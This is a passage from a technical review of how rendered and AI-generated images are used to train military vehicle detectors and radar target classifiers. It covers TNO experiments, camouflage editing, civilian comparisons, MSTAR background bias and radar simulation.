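Adding two photographs per vehicle to the varied rendered images raised the score by 29 points. The 800 rendered images of each vehicle helped about as much as six extra photographs of it, since two photographs with rendered images scored almost the same as eight without. Rendering is therefore worthwhile for an adversary's new vehicle but hardly for a Leopard, which anyone can photograph at an open day. With 24 photographs per vehicle, adding the low-variety rendered images gave no measurable improvement.

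The researchers also tried Grounding DINO, the general-purpose model that later drew the boxes on TNO's generated images. With 24 photographs and varied rendered images, it reached 94.7, the best score in the study. With two photographs it reached 56.6, well below the smaller detector. Its broad civilian training did not make up for a lack of military photographs, but it performed better than the smaller detector once it had enough of them.

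Shermeyer and colleagues found a similar effect. They trained on 45,000 synthetic images, then on about a tenth of the real ones, and reached 95.3 for finding aircraft, against 96.8 with all the real images. They did not train a detector on that tenth of the real images alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic images contributed, although the result became a popular argument that synthetic data can replace nine tenths of real data. Images of the same airfield on different dates could also appear in both the training and test sets, which favours any detector trained on real images of that airfield.

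Detectors have improved since *RarePlanes*, which used convolutional networks, the standard design of the time. These networks rely heavily on texture. Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, recommended transformer networks, which respond more to shape, along with stronger augmentation. The later TNO experiments follow this advice. Because texture is one of the things synthetic images get wrong, changing the detector can narrow the gap without changing the images.

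The order of training matters as well. In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), at West Point, trained a small detector to find tanks in drone pictures. They had 508 real training images, most apparently from the war in Ukraine. Their two synthetic sets were 1,254 frames from a game engine, some taken from YouTube clips, and 810 pictures from Stable Diffusion. They tested each trained version of the detector on 183 real images.

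Training on a mix of real and synthetic images gave mAP50 scores of about 70 and 72 for the two synthetic sets. Training on synthetic images and then real ones did almost as well. Both methods improved on real images alone by roughly 10%. The reverse order gave no significant improvement, presumably because the detector spent its last rounds adapting to synthetic tanks. The researchers had also kept some generated tanks without a main gun, since error-free images were hard to produce.

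The difference between the two synthetic sets is too small to rank them. The Stable Diffusion images did better on the validation pictures in most comparisons and the game-engine images did better on the test pictures, as one would expect from chance. The researchers divided their real pictures at random, so the test measures performance on more pictures of the same kind, not on pictures from a future war.

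It is still unclear why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that they keep the detector from learning shortcuts, because a quirk found only in synthetic images is no longer a reliable cue once some training images lack it. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mostly in their later layers, which combine simple cues into objects. A handful of photographs might be enough to adjust those layers. This approach requires at least some real images, and it fails if they are unrepresentative. The TNO scores varied more between runs with two photographs per vehicle than with eight or 24.

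### Training generators on generated images

A team that trains a detector on generated images uses each generator's output once. Training the next generator on generated images creates a different risk, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

A generator trained on another generator's output can lose rare views by chance. Suppose that 1% of a training set shows a vehicle from behind and that a generator reproduces this share perfectly. A team draws 200 images from it and trains a new generator on those alone. The chance that none of the 200 shows the rear is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, the new generator has no rear views to learn from, and neither does any generator trained on its output. Otherwise, the share still drifts up or down with each round and eventually reaches zero. Rare views therefore disappear first, and they are often the reason for making synthetic images.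 Errors also build up, since a tank generated without a gun becomes a training example for the next generator.

The simplest protection is to keep the original real photographs in the training set at every round, so that the rear view never disappears from the data. This requires knowing which images are real. Military teams often collect theirs from the web, where generated tanks now appear alongside photographed ones and clips from game engines may be unlabeled. Felter and colleagues downloaded such clips on purpose, but someone else looking for tank footage could do so by accident.

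### Testing on synthetic images

Testing on synthetic images avoids the expense of collecting a real test set, but a detector may score higher on them than it would on real images. The risk is greatest when the training and test images come from the same simulator, because every shortcut the detector has learned still works on the test images.

Heslinga and colleagues at TNO saw this gap in sonar. They used about 1,000 simulated views of two dummy munitions to train a classifier to tell the munitions from clutter on the seabed. When they presented the echoes as pictures of the seabed, the classifier did nearly as well on real munitions as on simulated ones. When they presented the same echoes as charts of frequency against angle, it did much worse on the real ones, which a test on simulated munitions alone would not have revealed. The gap therefore depends on which aspect of the data the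 classifier uses, as well as on the simulator.

In a separate study, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024), in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, asked whether a simulation can at least predict the conditions in which a detector will struggle. They filmed a road junction in Eindhoven by day and night, dry and in rain, and built a copy of it in a game engine. They then ran a standard detector, trained on civilian photographs, on 60 real and 1,000 simulated frames for each condition. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, with a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25:

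| Condition | Real junction | Simulated junction |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 79 | 73 |
| Day, rain | 79 | 72 |
| Night, dry | 76 | 56 |
| Night, rain | 61 | 59 |

In real images of the junction, darkness alone did little harm, but rain at night lowered the detector's score by 15 points. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 17 points and rain made no further difference, although it looked convincing to the human eye. A team relying on the simulation would therefore have expected the detector to do equally badly on dry and rainy nights. The exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern, because there were only 60 real frames per condition. The simulation also had a much higher ratio of trucks to cars, and the detector often missed trucks.

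The same study got better results with a closer copy of real footage, Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces five driving videos from Karlsruhe frame by frame. In both versions, the detector scored highest on the forest road and lowest on the busy intersection. Part of the remaining gap between synthetic and real came from how the two were labelled. The human annotators had missed many half-hidden cars, so the detector's correct detections of them counted as false alarms, while the simulator had labelled cars that no person could see. In the crowded urban scene, the detector had 3,028 false alarms on the real video and 913 on the copy.

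### Synthetic images as probes

A simulation that wrongly estimates a detector's score on real images may still help a team find the detector's weaknesses. Real images rarely allow a fair comparison between, for example, snowy and clear conditions, because the snowy images usually also come from a different region and camera. In a synthetic scene, the team can change the snow and keep everything else the same. The results suggest where the detector might fail, which the team can then check on real images.

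In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) made synthetic aerial images with a general-purpose generator, Google's Imagen 3. A language model wrote the prompts from combinations of scene type, season and weather, and a vision-language model checked what each image actually showed. The team then edited existing images to fill in rare combinations, ending with 5,453 images that covered 304 combinations.

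Several general-purpose models proposed the boxes, and a person accepted or rejected each one. This takes about one second per box, compared with 26 seconds to draw one by hand. The researchers avoided an ordinary detector because it might have shared the weaknesses they were looking for.

The researchers tested three detector designs, each trained on three real collections of aerial images. On synthetic images, the detectors repeatedly did worse on urban and industrial scenes, and their scores on real images followed much the same pattern. The researchers then labelled 2,284 real images of Miami and 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles, and added them to training sets that were at least ten times larger. Average precision at the 0.5 threshold improved by up to 13%. The final evidence still came from real photographs, and the synthetic images served only to identify where to collect them.

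The method suits cars better than rare military vehicles. Imagen 3's training data includes many cars seen from above, so a low score on a generated industrial estate probably reflects a weakness in the detector. If the picture shows a new howitzer, the detector may have failed because the generator drew the howitzer wrongly. A team could work around this by pasting in a rendered howitzer and letting the generator vary only the scenery. Panev and colleagues chose a closed generator after finding that the open-weight Stable Diffusion models often produced implausible perspectives or objects at inconsistent scales.

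## What an image generator adds to target recognition

An army can train a detector on generated images, see its score rise and still have gained little, because it could have reached the same score another way. The counterfactual gain is what a tool adds beyond what its user could have achieved without it. For a detector one can write it as

gain = S(with the tool) − S(best alternative without it)

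where S is again a score on real test images. The first term comes straight from a test. The second depends on what else the team could have done, so anyone who reports a gain has to pick an alternative, and the pick often decides the answer. A team with a few photographs and nothing else would have trained on those. A team with 3D models would have rendered more images. For a vehicle that stands in museums, somebody could simply have taken more photographs.

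### Fifteen vehicles, eight photographs each

An experiment Fokkinga and colleagues published in April 2026 allows all three comparisons on the same test photographs. It covers four armoured personnel carriers, two scout cars, three howitzers, two trucks and four vehicles that the researchers class as battle tanks, although one, the CV90, is an infantry fighting vehicle. The team trained a detector on 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle, 120 or 360 in all.

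The team generated 150 images of each vehicle with FLUX.1 [dev], fine-tuned on the same photographs, so the generated images required no additional photographs. It also took 150 rendered images per vehicle from its older 3D pipeline. It trained the detector on each combination three times, with different random seeds, and tested every version on 449 real photographs.

The table gives the average mAP50 of the three runs, with the standard deviation after the ±. In the last two rows, the generator also followed outlines taken from 3D models.

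| Training images | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 ± 3.0 | 83.1 ± 0.5 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 ± 1.9 | 85.9 ± 1.1 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 ± 0.8 | 87.9 ± 0.5 |
| Real, generated and rendered | 79.1 ± 0.6 | 88.4 ± 0.3 |
| Real and outline-guided | 76.0 ± 2.7 | 88.2 ± 1.9 |
| Real, outline-guided and rendered | 82.7 ± 1.1 | 89.3 ± 1.5 |

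With eight photographs of each vehicle, adding generated images raises a team's score from 62.9 to 70.9, a gain of 8.0 points. If the team already renders images, it starts from 77.8, and the same generated images raise its score to 79.1, a gain of only 1.3 points. A team that can use only one of the two methods scores 6.9 points lower with the generator than with rendering. With 24 photographs per vehicle, the generator adds 2.8 points without rendering and 0.5 with it.

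Adding sixteen photographs of each vehicle raises the score by 20.2 points, from 62.9 to 83.1. If each photograph helped equally, about six more per vehicle would match the generator's 8-point gain. The actual number is probably smaller, because early photographs tend to help more than later ones.

Outline guidance makes the largest difference. Eight real photographs combined with rendered and outline-guided images score 82.7, about the same as 24 real photographs alone. In total, the synthetic images replaced 240 photographs, and the generator added 4.9 points over rendering. This approach requires 3D models, and without them the best score with eight photographs is 70.9.

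The web supplied those 240 photographs, but for an adversary's newest vehicle another 16 may not exist.

Generated images produced a better detector than rendered images when each was used alone, but rendered images were the better addition to real photographs. A detector trained only on generated images scored 48.8 when the generator had learned from eight photographs per vehicle, and one trained only on rendered images scored 26.6.

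An earlier TNO result makes the generator's contribution look smaller still. In 2024, Heslinga and colleagues trained a detector on eight real photographs and 800 rendered images per vehicle. It scored 83.2 without an image generator, compared with 82.7 for the best combination two years later. With 24 photographs, the scores were 89.4 and 89.3. The detectors differ, so this comparison does not isolate the generator's effect, but it does show how much the limit of 150 images matters. Giving each method the same number of images makes the experiment fair, but rendering another 650 takes little extra work once the 3D models exist, and a real team would do it.

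### Differences smaller than the noise

Three runs is a small sample, and some of these gains are close to the variation between runs. One way to judge a difference between two averages is to divide it by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, each taken over three runs.

| Gain from the generator | Points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
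| 8 photographs, over no help | 8.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 photographs, over rendering | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 photographs, outline-guided, over rendering | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 24 photographs, over no help | 2.8 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 24 photographs, over rendering | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With so few runs, a ratio of 2.3 occurs by chance roughly one time in ten, and a ratio of 1.5 much more often. By this test, the gains of 8.0, 4.9 and 2.8 points are real, the gain of 1.3 is doubtful, and the gain of 0.5 is too uncertain to rely on.

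Even this is generous, because the runs differed only in their random seeds. Every run used the same test photographs and the same eight photographs chosen by the researchers, and another team's eight might be better or worse. There are 449 test photographs, about 30 per vehicle, so a gain of 1.3 points means roughly six more correct identifications.

### Close-up photographs

The test photographs mostly show a vehicle from nearby, and the detector's boxes already fitted tightly, with the stricter average, mAP50:95, only 2.4 to 6.6 points below mAP50. The hard part was identifying the vehicle. An operator watching drone video often has to find a vehicle only a few pixels wide before identifying it, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the detector finds vehicles that small.

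Outline guidance may also work less well for distant vehicles. The outlines contained only the vehicle, so the generator drew it more sharply than its surroundings. Fokkinga and colleagues think this did no harm when the vehicle filled the frame, but expect that it might when the vehicle appears small.

The researchers are unsure why the gains are small at 24 photographs. Scores near 88 may be close to the best possible on these pictures, or the synthetic images may add nothing more of use, and the test set is too easy to show which explanation is right.

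### Pasting vehicles into drone video

The inpainting study by Snel and colleagues uses civilian drone video, which provides the viewpoint missing from the vehicle photographs. Its 1,000 frames contain 27,447 labelled cars but only 2,192 vans, 1,036 trucks and 417 buses. When trained on these frames alone, the detector had an average precision of 60.0 for cars, 17.2 for vans, 12.5 for buses and 4.9 for trucks, with a mean of 23.7. These scores use an overlap of 0.25, an easier standard than mAP50, so they cannot be compared with the TNO vehicle scores.

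The team made 32 enlarged training sets by pasting in increasing numbers of buses, trucks or vans. They made half of the sets with the released AnyDoor model and half with a version fine-tuned on drone video. Thirteen of the sets raised the average score and 19 lowered it.

Bus scores improved most reliably. Doubling the number of buses with the released model raised the bus score by 5.2 points, and a tenfold increase raised it by 4.3, so nearly all the gain came from the first few hundred pasted buses. The gain disappeared at twenty times the original number, but results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Truck scores rose by up to 5.9 points, but only with the fine-tuned model.

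Every quantity of pasted vans lowered the average. With the released model and twenty times the original number of vans, the average fell by 8.3 points and the score for cars fell by 14.5, although the team hadn't meant to change anything about cars. A van looks much like a car from above, and confusion between the two rose from 2% to 6% after the team added five times the original number of vans. Cars were the most common vehicle in the test images, so a detector that labels vehicles as vans too readily has many chances to be wrong. An army could have the same problem if it added hundreds of pictures of a rare armoured carrier and its detector began mislabelling the common one.

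Repeated scenery probably contributed, because the team placed one new vehicle at a time into the same 1,000 frames. Each new vehicle replaced one of the five largest in its frame, to leave room for detail, which helps explain why larger objects gained more than small ones. About one pasted vehicle in 25 had visible faults, such as missing parts, compared with about one in 50 after fine-tuning.

The best of the 32 sets, a modest number of all three vehicle types from the fine-tuned model, gained 3.4 points. That gain is probably somewhat inflated by chance, because it was picked from 32 results. It is also measured against training with no added images. The team had held back the rest of a larger public collection to imitate scarcity, but did not test how many of those real frames would have produced the same gain as the pasted buses. In tests of X-Paste, an earlier civilian system that Snel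 and colleagues describe, generated objects raised the detection score by 1.9 points, while real objects cut from web pictures raised it by 2.3.

### Camouflage and black bars

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on vehicles hidden under branches, nets or multi-spectral covers. These change a vehicle's surface but leave its outline largely intact. The detector's mAP50:95 score fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

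The researchers then added camouflage to their training photographs with two general-purpose, open-weight editing models, Flux.2 Dev from Black Forest Labs and Qwen Image Edit from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, they also laid plain black bars across the photographs. The bars hide part of the vehicle but do not resemble camouflage. This kind of masking is older than diffusion models, and Hofmeijer and colleagues list several varieties in their review.

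| Extra training images | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux.2 Dev | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen Image Edit | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen Image Edit, fine-tuned | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Black bars, which take only a few lines of code, gain 5.8 points over no help. Qwen gains 13.1 points, 7.3 more than the bars. Flux.2 gains 4.6, which is 1.2 less than the bars, though its three runs varied too widely for that difference to mean much. A study that tested only Flux.2, and compared it only with no help, would have reported a success.

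Qwen's gain depends on its training data. It draws branches convincingly, and on foliage the detector scored 15.6 points higher with Qwen's images than with the bars. The training data probably included few multi-spectral covers, and on these Qwen's images left the detector 4.5 points worse than no extra images. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each with a real camouflaged vehicle and a version from which Qwen had removed the camouflage, raised the multi-spectral score to 76.5. A larger share of synthetic images raised it to 79.8, but the average over all camouflage fell to 64.9.

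Using too many edited images in training generally lowered the detectors' scores. The best mixture was a quarter synthetic and three quarters real. A detector trained only on Qwen's edits scored 54.9, below the detector that had never seen camouflage, and one trained only on Flux.2's edits scored 30.0. The researchers think these detectors learned flaws in the edited images that real photographs don't have. Removing faulty images by hand, about a tenth of the total, made no meaningful difference.

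The team did not compare its method with training the detector on real camouflage. It had 75 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, which it used to fine-tune the generator and deliberately kept out of the detector's training. Some showed vehicles that were not in the test, but training the detector directly on the rest would have shown whether they were more useful there or in the generator. The test set has 303 web photographs of seven vehicle classes, again mostly close up, with few examples of some combinations of vehicle and camouflage. The researchers also used only one detector.

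### Civilian evidence

Civilian researchers have worked on generated training images for longer than military researchers, and have mostly asked whether they could replace real images. Two papers from 2023 set the pattern, though generators have changed since. *AI-Generated Images as Data Source* (2023) reports that models trained only on generated images were worse at classifying everyday objects than models trained on real ones, but that adding generated images to real ones helped. *Real-Fake* (2023) added generated images to the full real training sets of seven datasets and found gains of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

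Geng and colleagues argued in 2024 that other studies had compared generated images with the wrong alternative. They compared them instead with real images retrieved from the generator's own training collection. For recognizing aircraft types, 15,000 retrieved photographs helped as much as 500,000 generated images, and adding generated images to the full set of retrieved ones lowered the score.

To separate the effect of surface flaws from that of wrong details, the team used Stable Diffusion to partly redraw the real photographs, which added the generator's typical flaws but kept the right number of engines on the aircraft. Any amount of redrawing hurt the recognition of aircraft types, but moderately redrawn photographs still gave better results than wholly generated ones, so both surface flaws and wrong details matter.

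*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites this work as a caution and lists military uses that researchers are exploring, such as finding ships in satellite images and watching a perimeter.

Better generators have not closed the gap since then. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each model for 500 images of each of 200 everyday things, giving only the name, and trained a classifier on the images. Accuracy was 73.0% with real photographs, 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with FLUX.1 [dev] and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). Detectors showed the same decline, with scores at the 0.5 threshold of 47.6 for real photographs, 32.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 17.2 for FLUX and 8.2 for Qwen-Image.

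The newer models produce better-looking but less varied images. The object tends to be in the middle, in plain view, against a blurred or empty background. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on other pictures from the same model, so it had learned that narrow range of images very well. Prompting with detailed descriptions instead of bare names restored much of the variety, but the researchers wrote those descriptions from the real photographs, which a team short of photographs wouldn't have.

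This is consistent with the TNO work, which relies on FLUX. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used generated images instead of real ones, and TNO's detector also did worse with that substitution, scoring 48.8 against 62.9. The detector improved when TNO added generated images to the photographs that had trained the generator, using varied descriptions that a language model had modelled on those photographs' captions.

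Models from the Qwen family came last among the newer generators in the civilian test but first in the camouflage test. In the camouflage test, Qwen edited real photographs that already varied in viewpoint and scenery, so it only had to add the branches. An army with photographs to edit can therefore expect more from these models than one that has only a target's name to use as a prompt.

Studies that add generated images to real ones report gains of very different sizes. *Diffusion-Based Synthetic Brightfield Microscopy Images for Enhanced Single Cell Detection* (2025) reports only a slight improvement in finding cells, although experts could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. In *FLORA*, Patrício, Dehban and Ventura (2025) fine-tuned a FLUX model for six specialised detection tasks, including road traffic and brain scans, and added 500 generated images to the real ones in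 each. Detection scores rose by 5 to 24 points across the six tasks.

A later study from the same Lisbon institute was much less encouraging. Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, used the same six tasks, a different FLUX model, and 200 real images per task with up to 200 generated ones. Scores on held-out test images rose in four tasks and fell in two, with an average gain of 3 points. On road traffic, where the earlier study had gained 21.3 points, the score fell by 2.8. One of the gains, 3.1 points on a robot competition, came with a standard deviation of more than 16. The studies differ in the number of generated images and in how they trained and tested, and Félix and colleagues did not rerun the earlier method, so it is unclear which difference matters.

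The Lisbon group also looked for a way to tell from the generated images whether they would improve the detector. Measures of how closely generated images resemble real ones barely correlated with the detector's improvement. Filtering out weak candidates lowered the score more often than it raised it. Repainting randomly chosen objects produced a larger average gain on the validation images than the rule the team later used, which targeted sizes and positions that the real images lacked.

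For now, the only reliable way to learn what generated images add is to train the detector with and without them and test both versions on real photographs. This is difficult for the armies that need the images most, because they have few real photographs. In their harder case, Fokkinga and colleagues had 120 real photographs for training and used another 599 to choose between versions of the detector and to test it. A team with only eight photographs of a new vehicle can generate as many images as it likes but has no reliable way to find out whether they helped.

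## Radar and infrared images

General-purpose image generators learned mainly from photographs, but many military sensors record radar echoes or heat. According to *From Spaceborne to Airborne* (2025), Stable Diffusion's billions of training pictures included no radar data. *SARLO-80* (2026), which introduces a collection of matched radar and optical images, notes that progress in generating pictures from text has been almost entirely in optical images. A generator can therefore help with radar or infrared only if something it learned from photographs also applies to those images, or if fine-tuning teaches it what it lacks.

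### How a radar image forms

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed pictures of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. Its antenna sends microwave pulses to one side and records the echoes. The delay t between pulse and echo gives the distance to the reflecting object, d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. To separate objects along the flight path, a computer combines echoes received at many points on the path as if one much longer antenna had received them. The image has distance from the radar on one axis and position along the flight path on the other.

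Radar images distort tall objects. If the radar points 30° below the horizontal, a turret roof 3 metres up is 3 × sin 30°, or 1.5 metres, closer to the antenna than the ground beneath it, so the image shows it 1.5 metres too near the aircraft. At 60° the shift is 2.6 metres. The ground behind the vehicle appears black because no pulse reached it.

A flat armour plate reflects a radar pulse away from the antenna unless the plate faces it squarely. Two plates that meet at a right angle can reflect the pulse straight back. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, and turning it a few degrees can remove some and add others. Pulses also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the same tank looks different on rough and smooth soil.

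Each pixel also adds up waves from many small reflectors. The common X-band radars have a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. Moving one reflector 0.75 centimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, so an echo that reinforced its neighbour now cancels it. This mix of reinforcement and cancellation produces a grain called speckle all over the image.

A generator can imitate the grain, shadow and bright points of a radar image but place some of the points where no corner of the vehicle could have reflected a pulse from the radar's direction. Few people would notice, but a classifier trained on the image would learn the false points along with the true ones.

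### MSTAR

Most published work on recognising vehicles in radar images uses one collection, MSTAR. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced it in 1995 and 1996 (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*). The standard test has ten classes: nine Soviet-designed military vehicles and a bulldozer. Classifiers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and are tested on 3,203 taken at 15°. Modern classifiers identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

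Much of that score does not depend on the vehicle. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports, as one of MSTAR's flaws, that classifiers score highly even when the target is absent, because training and test images share the same background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect with a modern network. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the classifier on the frames. It still identified 73.3% of the missing vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

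*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger collection to reduce the field's reliance on MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya ran the same controls on it, first with training and test images from the same scenes, then with training images from sandstone and bare soil and test images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

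| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

In new scenes, the background misled the classifier. Removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the classifier was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

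Viewing angle is also less of a challenge in MSTAR, since its training and test angles differ by only 2°. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding images from more angles didn't help unless one of those angles was closer to the test angle.

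Adding training images from missing angles for some vehicles can make a classifier worse at recognizing the others. With a 45° gap between training and test angles, accuracy was 22.4% when no class had training images at the test angle. When most classes had them, accuracy on the few that didn't fell to 9.0%, because the classifier mostly mistook those vehicles for ones it had seen from that angle. An army that generates missing views only for its common targets might therefore get worse at identifying rare ones.

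### Diffusion models built from scratch

Several teams have trained diffusion models from random parameters on radar images alone. These models use the same method as Stable Diffusion but have not learned from photographs, so their results are weak evidence about general-purpose generators. The results do show what the method can learn from a small set of radar images.

Qosja, Wagner and O'Hagan (2024), in *SAR Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 2,693 MSTAR images at the Fraunhofer radar institute in Germany. They compared it with generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The diffusion model scored 0.38 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, and the best adversarial network scored 1.59. Training the diffusion model first on 14,300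 pictures of empty MSTAR terrain lowered its score to 0.23.

The team didn't test whether the images improve a classifier. Given Shaya's results, a better imitation of MSTAR's fields could well improve the realism score without helping a classifier recognize tanks.

In *SAR Data Generation Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Crump, Kompella and colleagues tested whether generated radar images could make up for missing viewing angles. The project included the US Naval Research Laboratory. They used three MSTAR vehicles, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and kept only images of each from a different third of the compass. A classifier trained on this reduced set was right 34.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for one trained on the full set. Always answering "BMP-2" would have scored 43%. The researchers then trained a diffusion model on the reduced set and used it to generate images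 of each vehicle from all directions. Adding those images to the classifier's training data raised its accuracy to 63.0%.

The older generators reached 60.8% and 60.2% on the same task, only two or three points below diffusion's 63.0%, which is still far below 94.4%. The generator had no images of a BMP-2 from most directions, so it could only infer the vehicle's bright points from how the other two vehicles looked from those directions.

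Crump and colleagues also removed training images at random. With 80% of the images left, adding generated images raised accuracy from 93.5% to 95.6%. With 60% left, it raised accuracy from 49.3% to 89.1%. Without generated images, accuracy therefore fell 44 points when another fifth of the images was removed, which is suspicious. Each classifier trained for 30 passes through its data, so one with fewer images also got fewer updates, and some of the gain from generated images may come from longer training.

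### Adapting a photograph generator to radar

ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, tried to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose model with open weights, to radar images. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (Debuysère, Trouvé and colleagues, 2025) compares retraining the whole denoising network with training small add-on corrections of the kind TNO trained for its vehicles. The project used 100,000 images from an airborne radar and was partly funded by the French defence ministry.

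Adding corrections to the denoising network wasn't enough. To check whether the images matched their prompts, the team had a separate model rank 16 captions by how well they fitted each image. The correct caption ranked 1.61 on average when the denoising network was fully retrained, and about 2.3 when it had only corrections. TNO could teach FLUX a new vehicle from eight photographs because FLUX already produced convincing photographs, whereas the radar generator also had to learn the geometry and speckle of radar images.

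Realism was also hard to measure. The version whose pixel brightness matched real radar data most closely sometimes produced marks that looked like handwriting. The best overall version still produced too few dark pixels and too many bright ones. Forest, mountains and water made up 77% of the training images. The team did not test whether the generated images help a classifier with recognition.

ONERA also used the adapted model to add detail to images from its physics-based simulator. The model filled some ambiguous shadow regions with plausible vegetation, which Debuysère and colleagues count as an improvement. But a true radar shadow returns no echo, so vegetation inside one could not appear in a real radar image.

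The most direct test of general-purpose generators uses civilian aircraft. In *PriSAR*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took radar images of four types of light aircraft at an airport in Shanxi, China. They fine-tuned several of these generators on 1,870 of the images, which covered directions 10° apart, and generated images for the directions in between. They then trained a classifier on real and generated images to identify the aircraft type and the direction. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

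| Training images | Aircraft type | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.887 | 0.109 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.823 | 0.077 |
| Real and Flux | 0.995 | 0.769 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.994 | 0.782 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 3D guide | 1.000 | 0.939 |

The newer generators improved the classifier a great deal, while the oldest made it worse. The 3D guide helped most where geometry mattered. A program builds the guide by tracing virtual rays off a 3D model of the aircraft for up to three bounces, then passes the resulting cloud of expected bright points to the generator. The guide is the radar counterpart of the outlines that improved TNO's generated photographs of vehicles.

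Gains this large probably won't transfer to military targets. The generators had about 470 real images of each aircraft, far more than an army is likely to have of an adversary's new vehicle. The classifier trained only on real images scored low on direction partly because it had no examples of half the directions in the test. All the pictures came from one airport, so the background may have helped here too. Zhang and colleagues call for tests on other collections.

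### Calculating the echoes

A physics-based simulator calculates a radar image from a 3D model instead of learning what such images look like. Salsa, from the French company Scalian, sends rays at the model, follows their bounces between vehicle and ground, and computes the reflected field at the last surface. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) work at Scalian and the French defence procurement agency, so the results in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* are the developers' own.

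They took one ready-made 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet and gave its surfaces generic materials. They simulated 21,600 images and trained a classifier only on these. It classified 86% of the real MSTAR test images correctly. When Scalian's team simulated each view over 30 different ground surfaces, accuracy reached 87%. Ignoring the variety of ground could lower accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

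The 86% score is better evidence that a classifier recognises vehicles than the 99% reached by classifiers trained on real MSTAR images. The team randomised the background in its simulated images, so its classifier could not memorise MSTAR's fields. Part of the gap between the scores may exist because classifiers trained on the real images rely on the background. Earlier attempts to train on simulated images alone had reached 65% and 71% in the studies that Camus and colleagues review.

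Simulation can be faster than generation, although a common argument for generators is that simulation is slow. Scalian reports that Salsa made 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, or less than 0.03 seconds each. On the same type of card, the PriSAR generator took 13.1 seconds per image, after 48 seconds on an ordinary processor to prepare the 3D guide for each direction. Salsa gains its speed by leaving out some effects of the radar's movement. Crump and colleagues object to simulators for a different reason, which is that they are often expensive and proprietary.

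So an army that has a 3D model of a vehicle can already simulate it, and an army without one can't give a generator the guide that helped most. Generators are more useful for scenery, since most simulators handle single objects better than whole landscapes.

### Infrared images

Objects reflect some heat radiation as well as emitting it, and an infrared camera records both. The power a surface emits per square metre is

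P = εσT⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. An engine cover at 57 °C (330 K) emits (330/300)⁴, or 1.46 times, as much as the same material at 27 °C (300 K). The contrast is larger still at the shorter infrared wavelengths that many military cameras use. Polished metal has a low emissivity and mostly reflects its surroundings.

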